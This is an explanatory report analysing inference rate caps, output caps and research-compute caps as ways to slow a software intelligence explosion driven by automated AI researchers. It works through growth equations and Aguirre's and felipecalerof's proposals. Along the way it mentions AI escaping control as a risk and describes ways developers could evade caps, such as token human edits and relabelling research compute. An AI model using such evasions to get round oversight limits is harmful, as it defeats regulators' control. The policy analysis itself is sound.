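# Inference rate caps as a brake on a software-only intelligence explosion

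## Automated AI research and limits on operations per second

An inference rate cap is a legal or technical limit on how many arithmetic operations per second AI systems may perform while they run. Writers on AI policy have proposed such caps, and similar limits, to slow AI development once AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. They worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems that improve AI software might finish each round of research faster than the last. Progress could then accelerate even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this scenario a software intelligence explosion.

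A developer uses its chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model does its task well. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as an answer for a customer or a piece of research code. Both are measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and FLOP/s is the number of operations they perform per second. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimated that training the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

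### The feedback loop

Running a model once takes far less computation than training it, so a developer that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that hardware able to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

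Suppose the model can do everything a human AI researcher does, so that each running copy is an automated researcher. The copies read earlier results, propose changes to how developers build and run models, write the code and test it. Some of the changes make the software more efficient, so a given piece of research takes fewer operations. The chips still perform the same number of operations per second, but they can now run more copies, or copies of a better model, in the next round of research.

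Forethought allows that the first automated researchers might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the compute needed for the same work.

With full automation, research labour L (the research work done per hour) equals C × A, where C is the computation per second that runs the AI researchers and A is software efficiency, the useful research work that one unit of computation yields. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a product of the same form, algorithm quality times inference compute, and calls it effective compute. A combines two kinds of software improvement, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes. The AI can do more per operation on tasks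 it already handles, or it can learn to handle research tasks that only humans could do before. In that paper's model, the share of tasks AI can do stays below one, and humans always do some of the research.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that measures progress in papers. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas are gone. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, the pace stays constant. If the requirement triples each time, from 2 papers to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the requirement rises by only half each time,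 from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The intervals keep shrinking and add up to 8 months, at which point the model, taken literally, gives infinite progress. Physical limits would intervene at some point, though Forethought thinks a lot of progress could happen first.

Takeoff starts when AI labour matches human labour in AI research, and its duration is the time from then to a stated higher level. Writers define these endpoints differently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes its milestones from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its takeoff period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same endpoints and assumes that, with the same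 compute, research goes ten times as fast at the upper endpoint as at the lower one. An Automated Coder may still be worse than people at choosing what to investigate, so takeoff measured from that milestone can start earlier than takeoff measured from parity across all of AI research.

### What a rate cap can count

Deliberately slowing AI is now called "pacing". According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research. A rate cap is one possible way to do this, but "operations per second" doesn't specify whose operations the regulator counts, and that choice changes how the cap affects AI self-improvement.

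If the regulator applies the limit to each AI system separately, a developer that reaches it with one system can start another, unless the rule counts the two as one. The limit's effect therefore depends on how the law defines a single system.

Adding up all the systems that a developer uses for research closes that gap. The total may cover only the inference of automated researchers, which leaves the developer free to run as many experiments as it likes. It may also include the experiments, meaning the computation used to test ideas and train models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats inference and experiments as separate inputs to research, which is a reason to check whether a cap on "research compute" covers one or both. Neither version limits the computation used to serve customers, which gives the developer a motive to label research as customer service.

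If a cap covers all of a developer's inference, the developer gains nothing by passing research off as customer service, because both count toward the same limit. The developer can still choose which use to cut. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of inference serves customers and 10% runs automated researchers. If the cap cut total inference to a tenth, the developer could keep every researcher running by giving up all its customers. That would ruin most firms, but shifting only some inference from customers to research would not. The cap would still not cover experiments and training.

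The word "inference" could mislead anyone drafting such a rule because it has more than one meaning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses it to mean serving customers, as opposed to advancing the frontier or working on safety. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the inference compute that matters is the part that runs automated researchers. A statute that capped only inference for customers would not limit the feedback loop from automated research.

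Some proposals would limit the speed of each agent instead. The chapter *How to not build AGI* in *Keep the Future Human* lists a "speed limit" on how fast a model can run among the functions that AI chips could support. The appeal is that people could oversee slower agents more easily. Aguirre doubts that a chief executive could keep up if his whole staff worked a hundred times faster than he did. But a limit on each agent's speed doesn't limit the number of agents, so the operations saved by slowing each copy can be used to run more copies.

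All of these rules limit operations or speed, but better software gets more research out of each operation. A rate cap limits C, while L still grows with A. An output cap limits L, the cognitive work done per hour, so the permitted C has to fall whenever A rises. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that pace, a constant output cap would halve the permitted FLOP/s twice a year (own arithmetic). The regulator would also have to measure research work, which is much harder than counting operations. Counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, would not solve the problem, because a better model gets more research out of the same number of tokens.

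Finally, the regulator has to choose the period over which to count operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit the operations a researcher or developer can use over a given period, from hardware caps, which limit hardware capacity. Under a yearly FLOP cap, a developer can use its whole allowance in one month. A hardware cap prevents this, though the developer can respond by running its chips for longer.

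### Aguirre's two caps

The best-specified proposal comes from Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that jurisdictions hosting AI systems impose hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute going into any AI model output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the compute rate of outputs. Both are starting values that governments could adjust. Reporting requirements would begin at a hundredth of these limits, 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. According to Aguirre, no trained system had reached 10²⁷ FLOP as of early 2025. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* put any model that exceeds either cap in the top risk tier, which would prohibit both training and deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap.

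He says the two limits would keep AI from being too powerful and from "operating too quickly". He concedes that total computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but argues that inspectors can measure and verify it, and that governments would have few firms to regulate because only a handful make the specialised chips. The chips could also help enforce the limits. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's activity and could stop a model by withholding the next licence.

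The *Appendixes* define the Inference Compute Rate as the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster. But the compute behind an output includes every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. The count goes back through the model's training, the preparation of its data and the outputs of any other AI models that fed into it, and stops only where a human made a significant change to the input.

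That stopping rule determines how the caps apply to automated research. Thousands of copies that read one another's results with no human in between form one causal web, and on a literal reading all their operations count together against the 10²⁰ limit. A human editor who substantially rewrites one group's findings before another group sees them would split the web in two. The *Appendixes* also exclude trial models that a developer trained and then discarded on the basis of human judgment. A laboratory could therefore stay under the caps by keeping people involved between stages of its research. That may be partly what Aguirre would want, but it also encourages token human edits.

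The same recursion makes the cap on total computation apply to the loop. If automated researchers design their own successor without significant human input, their computation counts toward the successor's total, along with the training of the first model. A closed loop running at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s would use 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days (own arithmetic), so it would reach the cap in under four months. In this package, the cap on totals would halt a fully automated loop, and the rate cap alone determines how soon the loop reaches that point.

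The number of automated researchers that fit under 10²⁰ FLOP/s depends on how much computation each one needs, and Aguirre's estimates vary widely. He estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to keep up with human thought, and that a comparable Llama model with 405 billion parameters (weights) needs as little as 3 × 10¹⁴. For o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, he estimates about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to match a competent person's pace on the ARC-AGI test's puzzles. A common rule of thumb, two operations per parameter for each token, gives a much lower figure for the Llama model, about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s at his rate of seven tokens per second. This lower figure fits better with Forethought's figure of hundreds of thousands of copies running on the hardware that trained the model. The right-hand column below is this report's own arithmetic.

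| One copy at human speed | FLOP/s per copy | Copies under 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles (Aguirre) | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Original GPT-4, text (Aguirre) | 3 × 10¹⁵ | about 33,000 |
| Llama 405B, text (Aguirre) | 3 × 10¹⁴ | about 330,000 |
| Llama 405B, text (rule of thumb) | 6 × 10¹² | about 17 million |

The cap nearly amounts to a prohibition in the top row and is barely a restriction in the bottom row. The two Llama figures may differ partly because they count different things. Chips that generate text seldom run at their rated speed, so a limit on rated capacity binds sooner than a limit on operations performed. In Aguirre's own estimates, the computation needed for roughly the same performance fell tenfold from GPT-4 to Llama, so an unchanged cap would allow ten times as many copies.

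*How to not build AGI* acknowledges this weakness, noting that better algorithms may eventually require a lower limit or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and says a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. He proposes an international agency with the power to lower the limits as algorithms improve, which would gradually turn a rate cap into something like an output cap. He thinks the caps are unlikely to prevent AI systems powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limits are quite low, so he relies on strict liability and licensing for those systems.

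### A cap and a tax on research compute

The Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, instead proposes limiting the compute that developers use for research. The writer is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but wants the tools ready in case of a software intelligence explosion or strong evidence of catastrophic risk. The main tool is a hard cap on the compute a company may use for research and development in a given year, which limits its average rate of use over those twelve months. Just below the cap, a tax applies to use past a threshold, at a marginal rate that rises with use, so small firms pay nothing. As a backstop, a separate cap limits the total compute for each training run.

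felipecalerof argues for having both a cap and a tax because they suit different harms. Caps suit harms that arrive suddenly once capability or its growth crosses some line, such as catastrophic misuse or an AI escaping control. Taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as social disruption that people need time to adapt to. A tax also raises revenue and lets the most valuable research continue. But it restrains research less as better algorithms make companies willing to pay more for each unit of compute, and a developer in the early stages of a software intelligence explosion might be willing to pay a great deal.

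The case for limiting research compute as a whole, instead of large training runs, rests on an estimate that the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research compute. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one estimate for one laboratory in one year and financial disclosures from smaller Chinese companies. If the ratio is roughly right, a limit on training runs alone would not restrict most of the computation behind algorithmic progress. Such a limit is still useful as a backstop because it keeps a company from using its whole research allowance on one enormous run.

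felipecalerof would count any compute or purchased access to AI models that the company controls and whose outputs benefit its research. The total is measured in FLOP and includes failed runs. It covers both automated researchers and the experiments they order, so the proposal is wider than an inference rate cap, and a developer could not escape it by moving chips from researchers to experiments. The developer could try to escape it by labelling research as customer inference or by splitting into several legal entities. An inspector could make a rough check by subtracting customer inference from all the compute the company owns, and a very large training run would be harder to disguise than scattered research work.

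Capping each company separately also leaves gaps across the field. Such a cap binds only the leaders, which lets followers catch up, and ideas spread between companies through publication and other routes. For these reasons, felipecalerof accepts that a field-wide cap might also be necessary. The post doesn't specify the level of the cap, whereas Aguirre gives numbers. Instead, felipecalerof favours adjusting the limits up or down as evidence comes in, with a larger allowance for companies that have an approved safety case (a documented argument that they can manage faster progress).

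### Work per hour and total work

Both proposals limit total computation as well as its rate. This makes sense because a rate cap alone doesn't limit how much computation a system can eventually do. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), discusses a company that spends 10²⁴ FLOP on a single important task, such as finding a more efficient machine-learning algorithm. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s the task takes just under three hours, and a cap that cuts the rate tenfold stretches it to a little over a day (own arithmetic). Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving as they spend more compute on a task, far beyond the most they spent on any task in training. For such models, a longer run can make up for a lower speed and may reach a result that a short run would have missed.

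For most products, a cap on the rate of production only causes delay. A factory limited to a tenth of its hourly output takes ten times as long to fill an order. Automated research differs because part of what it produces is a way to do more research with the same operations. Under a tenfold cap, the workforce starts out smaller and finds improvements more slowly, but each improvement still raises A, which the cap does not limit. The uncapped loop also already runs under a rate limit, which the cap lowers. In Forethought's toy model, the fixed stock of chips performs no more operations per second in the eighth month than in the first, yet progress can still accelerate.

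Lowering that ceiling could stop the self-reinforcing acceleration, stretch it over more calendar time, or delay its start without changing its shape. felipecalerof similarly distinguishes stretching the curve of AI capability from shifting it, and argues that only a slowdown that lasts through the dangerous range of capabilities gains time when preparation is most useful.

felipecalerof regards restrictions on research compute as the nearest thing to a speed brake that anyone can achieve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which calculated what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

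## How software progress changes when the rate of computation is fixed

Writers who model a software intelligence explosion usually start from an equation about human researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to theories in which a larger research effort makes an economy grow permanently faster, because the history of industrialised countries did not fit them. In his version research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on outside factors such as how fast the population grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the form that work on AI has adopted:

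dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate or hinder one another's work. The difficulty parameter β (beta) is above zero and describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises if L stays constant. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 30%.

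A fixed workforce therefore can't keep technology growing exponentially. According to Ord, Jones answered that better technology had also let the population grow exponentially, and that the extra people kept progress going.

### Replacing people with copies

Software progress adds researchers much faster when the researchers are automated, because a developer that doubles efficiency can immediately run twice as many copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that efficiency gains at the current pace would enlarge a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

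With full automation, L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β), so higher efficiency (A) has two opposite effects. It enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent of A, and it leaves harder problems to solve, which subtracts β. The growth rate rises with A if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1, stays constant if r = 1, and falls if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues add that progress accelerates only while r stays above 1, and r may decline along the way.

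Forethought's toy model, which measures progress in papers, is a special case with λ = 1. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the previous one, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.7. If each doubling takes three times as many, β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63 (own arithmetic).

Published values of r are directly comparable only if they use the same definition. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the ratio, but first multiplies λ by labour's share in producing software progress, which it sets at 0.5, with the rest going to compute for experiments. Its central value of 1.2 is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25.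 The same published r can therefore correspond to quite different values of λ and β.

Ord also cautions that A in this equation measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more capable.

### Cutting C by a factor of k

Suppose a regulator cuts C to a fraction 1/k of its former value and holds it there. C appears in the equation only once, in the factor C^λ, so at every level of A the software now improves k^λ times more slowly. The time between two levels of A is the sum of the times for all the small steps between them. Each step takes k^λ times as long, so the whole climb does too. For a climb from A₀ to A₁, with λ and β unequal, the sum comes to:

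time = (A₀^(β−λ) − A₁^(β−λ)) / ((λ−β) × δ × C^λ)

The cap changes only C^λ in the denominator. Because r doesn't depend on C, no fixed cap, however tight, can move r from above 1 to below 1. A loop that would have accelerated without the cap still accelerates under it, but takes k^λ times as long to reach each level of efficiency. The same factor applies to a loop that would have slowed down anyway.

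With λ = 0.6, a twofold cut in the rate of computation makes the process take 1.5 times as long, a tenfold cut 4 times as long and a hundredfold cut 16 times as long. A regulator who wanted it to take ten times as long would have to cut the rate about 46-fold (own arithmetic). The slowdown is smaller than the cut because copies duplicate some of each other's work, so when nine out of ten stop, the remaining copies still do some of what the others were doing.

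Forethought's simulations behave the same way. When the initial speed of software progress doubles, the whole explosion happens twice as fast and its peak pace doubles. A cap that halves the initial speed therefore makes the explosion take twice as long and halves its peak pace. The simulations include a limit on how good software can get, so the result doesn't depend on efficiency rising forever.

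If r stays above 1, the equation produces infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail. A cap leaves this feature in place too, and only delays the date. Ord shows that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date whenever the times for all the steps add up to a finite total. Multiplying the time for every step by k^λ gives a larger total that is still finite.

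### A thousandfold gain

As an example, let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2. Suppose efficiency tripled each year before automation. This is close to an estimate cited in Forethought's March 2025 report, that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose also that full automation makes efficiency grow eight times as fast at first, doubling about every four weeks. Forethought's simulations use speedups from 2 to 32, with 8 as the middle value, for a workforce in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher.

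Without a cap, efficiency rises a thousandfold in just under seven months (own arithmetic, like the other results for this example). The first tenfold gain takes 2.8 months, the second 2.2 and the third 1.8. Under a tenfold cap, the same three gains take about 11, 9 and 7 months, or about 2.3 years in total. The cap makes each gain take about four times as long, but progress still accelerates. In both cases, each tenfold gain takes about four-fifths as long as the one before.

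If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, with β = 0.75, then r = 0.8 and the loop slows down. The thousandfold gain takes about 1.4 years without a cap and 5.5 years with one, which is again a ratio of four.

Most of the speed comes from the assumption that automation makes research eight times as fast on the first day, rather than from the acceleration that follows. At r = 1.2, the growth rate only doubles over the thousandfold gain, which would take 0.79 years instead of 0.57 if the rate stayed at its initial level. If the initial speed-up were 32-fold, the gain would take about 0.57 years even with a tenfold cap, the same as in the uncapped example. If it were twofold, the gain would take 2.3 years uncapped and 9 years capped. So if a regulator's estimate of the initial speed-up is off by a factor of four, the predicted time is off by as much as the tenfold cap would change it.

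The assumed pace of software progress before automation matters in the same way. Forethought's simulations start from software that doubled every three months. That is much faster than tripling each year, partly because the simulations convert improvements in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies. Starting from that pace would divide every time in the example by about 2.5, with or without the cap.

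Under a tenfold cap, efficiency in the example would still start out growing about twice as fast as before automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at costs like today's, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A tenth of that would still be hundreds of thousands, while frontier companies employ thousands of people. In the example, only a 32-fold cap would cancel the initial speed-up completely. Even then, growth would accelerate, and efficiency would reach the thousandfold gain in about 4.5 years, compared with 6.3 years if it kept tripling every year.

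### Limiting output instead of operations

An output cap gives a different result. If the regulator freezes output (C × A) at its starting level, better software no longer enlarges the workforce. L is constant, and the equation returns to the case of a fixed human staff:

A^β = A₀^β + β × δ × L^λ × t

Efficiency now grows as a power of time, with exponent 1/β. At β = 0.5 it grows with the square of time, which is fast at first but slower than exponential growth in the long run. This holds whatever the value of r was before the cap, because labour no longer grows and so λ doesn't affect the exponent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches the same conclusion by comparing efficiency gains to population growth for automated researchers. It notes that a fixed population of them can't generate exponential growth in a model of this kind.

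The table compares the two kinds of cap for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. All the times are own arithmetic.

| Rule | Years to a tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Tenfold rate cap | 0.93 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Output frozen at its starting level | 0.49 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Output held at a tenth of its starting level | 2.0 | 8.2 | 28 |

The thousandfold gain in efficiency takes three times as long if output is frozen at its starting level as it does under a rate cap that cuts operations tenfold. For the first year and a half, efficiency rises further under the freeze than under the cap, because all the copies are still working. The two paths meet at a gain of about sixtyfold. After that, the developer under the cap is ahead because its workforce keeps growing, while the freeze holds the workforce constant.

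After discounting duplicated effort, every path in the table requires the same amount of research for a thousandfold gain, about seven years of work for the starting workforce. Without a cap, the workforce grows a thousandfold and finishes this research in under seven months. Under the tenfold rate cap, it starts at a tenth of its original size and ends at a hundred times its original size. Under the output freeze, it never grows and needs the full seven years.

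This is also why a fixed cap on FLOP/s becomes less restrictive over time. In the example, the capped developer's software becomes ten times as efficient after about eleven months. The developer is then running as many AI researchers as it did the day before the cap, while still obeying the law.

A regulator could also take a course between the two and lower the permitted FLOP/s by less than efficiency rises. Aguirre's proposed agency, which would reduce his limits as algorithms improve, could work like this. To stop the acceleration, the regulator has to lower the permitted rate in inverse proportion to A raised to the power 1 − 1/r. At r = 1.2 that means lowering the limit by about 11% each time efficiency doubles, whereas a full output freeze would halve it. At r = 2 the reduction is about 29% (own arithmetic).

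The 11% rule stops growth from accelerating, but it adds little delay over the range in the example. Combined with a tenfold initial cut, it lengthens the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 2.3 to 3.1 years, with growth continuing at twice the old pace. The rule matters more over larger gains, where even a mild acceleration builds up. A regulator also wouldn't know r, so to be safe it would have to tighten the cap by more than the best estimate implies.

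Chan and colleagues also mention limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which would regulate the growth rate directly instead of the labour that produces it.

### Measuring the output of automated researchers

To enforce an output cap, an inspector has to know how much research each operation yields, and estimates of how fast that yield rises vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a range that corresponds to gains of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. If two inspectors agreed on a limit today, and one then adjusted it by the low end of that range and the other by the high end, the amounts of computation they permitted would differ 25-fold after two years (own arithmetic).

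One workable method is to pick a fixed set of tasks and measure how many operations the newest system needs to complete them. The main estimate in that paper comes from such a measurement. From the prices of openly available models, the paper infers that the computation needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. But this figure rests on few models over a short period, and the paper averages it with estimates based on training.

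The result also depends heavily on the choice of task. Forethought's March 2025 report collects measurements of the halving time for training computation, meaning the time it took to halve the computation needed to train a system to a given standard. The halving time was 16 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for language translation, 4 months for the game of Go and 25 days for the computer game Dota. An output cap tied to image recognition would have tightened far too slowly for a developer whose research resembled Go or Dota.

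New abilities are even harder to quantify. The same report gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 so that it could hold an informative conversation. There is no obvious way to convert that change into a percentage gain in output. For an automated researcher, the equivalent might be a better sense of which experiments are worth running. A fixed set of tasks that specify the experiments in advance would not measure most of that improvement.

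Cutting output to a tenth requires agreement on the scale used to measure it. Ord illustrates the question of scale with chess, where players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. The same history of chess programs looks like steady linear progress in ratings and like exponential growth in strength. If a law required a program rated 3,600 to play at a tenth of its level, that could mean a tenth of its rating, which is 360 and well below an ordinary beginner, or a tenth of its strength, which is a rating of 3,200 (own arithmetic). A program rated 3,200 would still beat any human. Freezing output avoids this difficulty, because the regulator only has to judge whether today's output is greater than the starting level.

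Even a freeze requires the regulator to weigh different abilities against one another. If this year's system writes better code but proposes worse experiments than last year's, the regulator has to decide whether the system's output went up. A developer would have reason to improve whatever the official measure leaves out.

### How far the result survives other assumptions

The equation holds λ and β constant, lets efficiency rise without limit and treats research labour as a simple quantity. Some of these assumptions matter much less for the effect of a cap than for whether an explosion happens.

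The k^λ result holds even if β varies, as long as the rate of software progress is C^λ times a function of A alone. For example, if ideas suddenly become much harder to find after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, this happens at the same level of efficiency with or without a cap, and the capped developer takes k^λ times as long to reach it.

A ceiling on efficiency works the same way. Ord lists several limits that could end the process, from the physical limits of silicon chips to a shortage of the data that some skills require. In Forethought's simulations, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling, which is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. With the middle value of 11, r drops from 1.2 to below 1 after a gain of less than a hundredfold, and progress then begins to slow. A cap delays this slowdown but doesn't change the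 level of efficiency at which it begins. In the example above, the ceiling increases the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 0.57 to 0.67 years without a cap and from 2.3 to 2.7 years with one (own arithmetic).

The assumption that more copies can substitute for better ones is harder to defend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the paper's own model, people always do some of the research tasks, and progress on one task only partly makes up for a lack of progress on another. Under these conditions, an explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do to rise quickly enough.

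Neither condition depends on the amount of computation, so a fixed cap can't turn an explosion into a fizzle in this model either. But the cap may slow progress by less than k^λ. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, and the chips supply a thousand researchers' worth of labour for every human researcher. With the paper's central value for how easily tasks replace one another, and λ = 0.6, a tenfold cut in inference slows progress by a factor of only 1.9 at that moment (own arithmetic). Much of the lost AI labour was adding little, because the remaining human tasks were already limiting progress.

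Human labour also weakens the effect of the cap, and Ord notes that writing L as C × A leaves it out. If AI and human labour are equal and interchangeable, a tenfold cut in AI labour reduces total labour from 2 units to 1.1 and slows progress by a factor of about 1.4. The full factor of 4 applies once human labour is negligible by comparison.

So far C has been constant even without a cap. This fits the definition of a software intelligence explosion, but in practice AI companies keep buying chips. Holding C constant therefore understates the effect of a cap, because a fixed limit would also stop the developer's compute from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* allows a rough estimate of the difference. In its model, research speed at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the pace. Installed compute doubles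 every six months, and takeoff lasts 18 months. If research compute instead stopped growing on the first day, takeoff would last about 32 months. If a cap held it at a tenth of its starting level, takeoff would last about 100 months (own arithmetic). The lost growth lengthens takeoff by a factor of 1.8, and the tenfold cut lengthens it by a further factor of 3.2.

"Research compute" in that model covers both experiments and automated researchers. How much a cap on inference alone would slow progress depends on whether labour and experiments can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates, one suggesting that they can and the other that they can't.

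Finally, the size of the stretch depends on λ, and an error in λ can't cancel out. A tenfold cap slows progress by a factor of 2 if λ is 0.3, by 4 if it is 0.6, and by the full 10 if it is 1, meaning extra researchers never duplicate one another's work. A value that fits a few thousand human researchers may not fit millions of copies of one model, which might think of the same ideas at the same time. If λ falls as the workforce grows, the cap slows progress less as the explosion proceeds, although the explosion also becomes weaker. λ describes only the effect of changing the number of researchers working at once, but a developer could also respond to a cap by keeping every copy and running each one more slowly.

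## Slower researchers or fewer researchers

A developer can use the same number of operations per second to run a few fast copies of a model or many slow ones. The computation that runs 1,000 copies could instead run 100 copies ten times as fast, or 10,000 copies at a tenth of the speed, as far as the hardware permits. These three workforces don't get the same amount of research done.

Some research steps have to follow one another, because a researcher usually needs to know why one idea failed before choosing the next. In the time it used to take to try one idea and learn from the result, a researcher working ten times as fast can do so ten times in a row. Ten researchers at the old speed can try ten ideas in that time, but none of them can build on the others' results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,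 gives the example of a robot-making factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

Parallel workers also repeat one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents that shared their notes and results while working on libexpat, a software library. Two independently chose the same feature to build next. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, and one posted a note to claim its next direction, but the other built the same thing anyway. Within 13 minutes the pair had built two features twice, and the second versions added nothing to the best score. Copies of one model may be especially prone to this because they share biases. For example, Trammell thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster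 than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

### Speed and copies as separate inputs

Let s be the speed of each copy and n the number of copies. Research effort is then s × n^λ, while the computation needed is proportional to s × n. The exponent λ applies only to n, because making every copy faster does not add to the overlap between them. A regulator can limit the total, the speed or both:

- If a cap cuts total computation k-fold and the developer runs fewer copies at the old speed, n falls to n/k. Progress slows by k^λ, as in the previous section.
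- If a rule cuts each agent's speed k-fold but leaves total computation alone, the developer can run k times as many copies. Effort becomes (s/k) × (kn)^λ, so progress slows by k^(1−λ).
- If both limits apply, the developer runs the same number of copies, each at 1/k of the old speed. Progress slows by the full factor of k.

With λ = 0.6 and k = 10, the three factors are about 4.0, 2.5 and 10. A developer facing only a cap on the total would therefore shut down copies instead of slowing them all.

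Forethought's simple economic model of research also treats speed and copies separately. Having 30 AI systems per human researcher makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and running each at 30 times human speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 15. These factors are smaller than s × n^λ alone would give because the model attributes half of software progress to experiment compute. If a law limited every agent to human thinking speed and the developer used the same computation to run 900 copies per human researcher, the combined factor would fall from 15 to about 7.7 (own arithmetic), so research would still go much faster than it did with people.

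The formula assumes that agents spend all their time thinking. If they spend half of it waiting for experiments that a speed limit doesn't affect, a tenfold cut in thinking speed makes each round 5.5 times as long instead of ten times (own arithmetic).

### How fast the hardware can run each copy

Taken literally, s × n^λ implies that the fewest and fastest copies possible are best whenever λ is below 1. But running each copy faster reduces the hardware's total output. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how much total output an operator loses by serving each user faster.

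To produce a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and then does the arithmetic. One read can serve many copies, so operators process copies in batches. In the simplest case, with short texts and a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 300 copies can share each read before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading (own arithmetic from Erdil's formula). A batch larger than that slows every copy without making tokens cheaper.

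An operator can make each copy faster by splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip reads fewer weights. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes microseconds however little data it carries. Beyond a certain number of chips, these delays outweigh the time saved.

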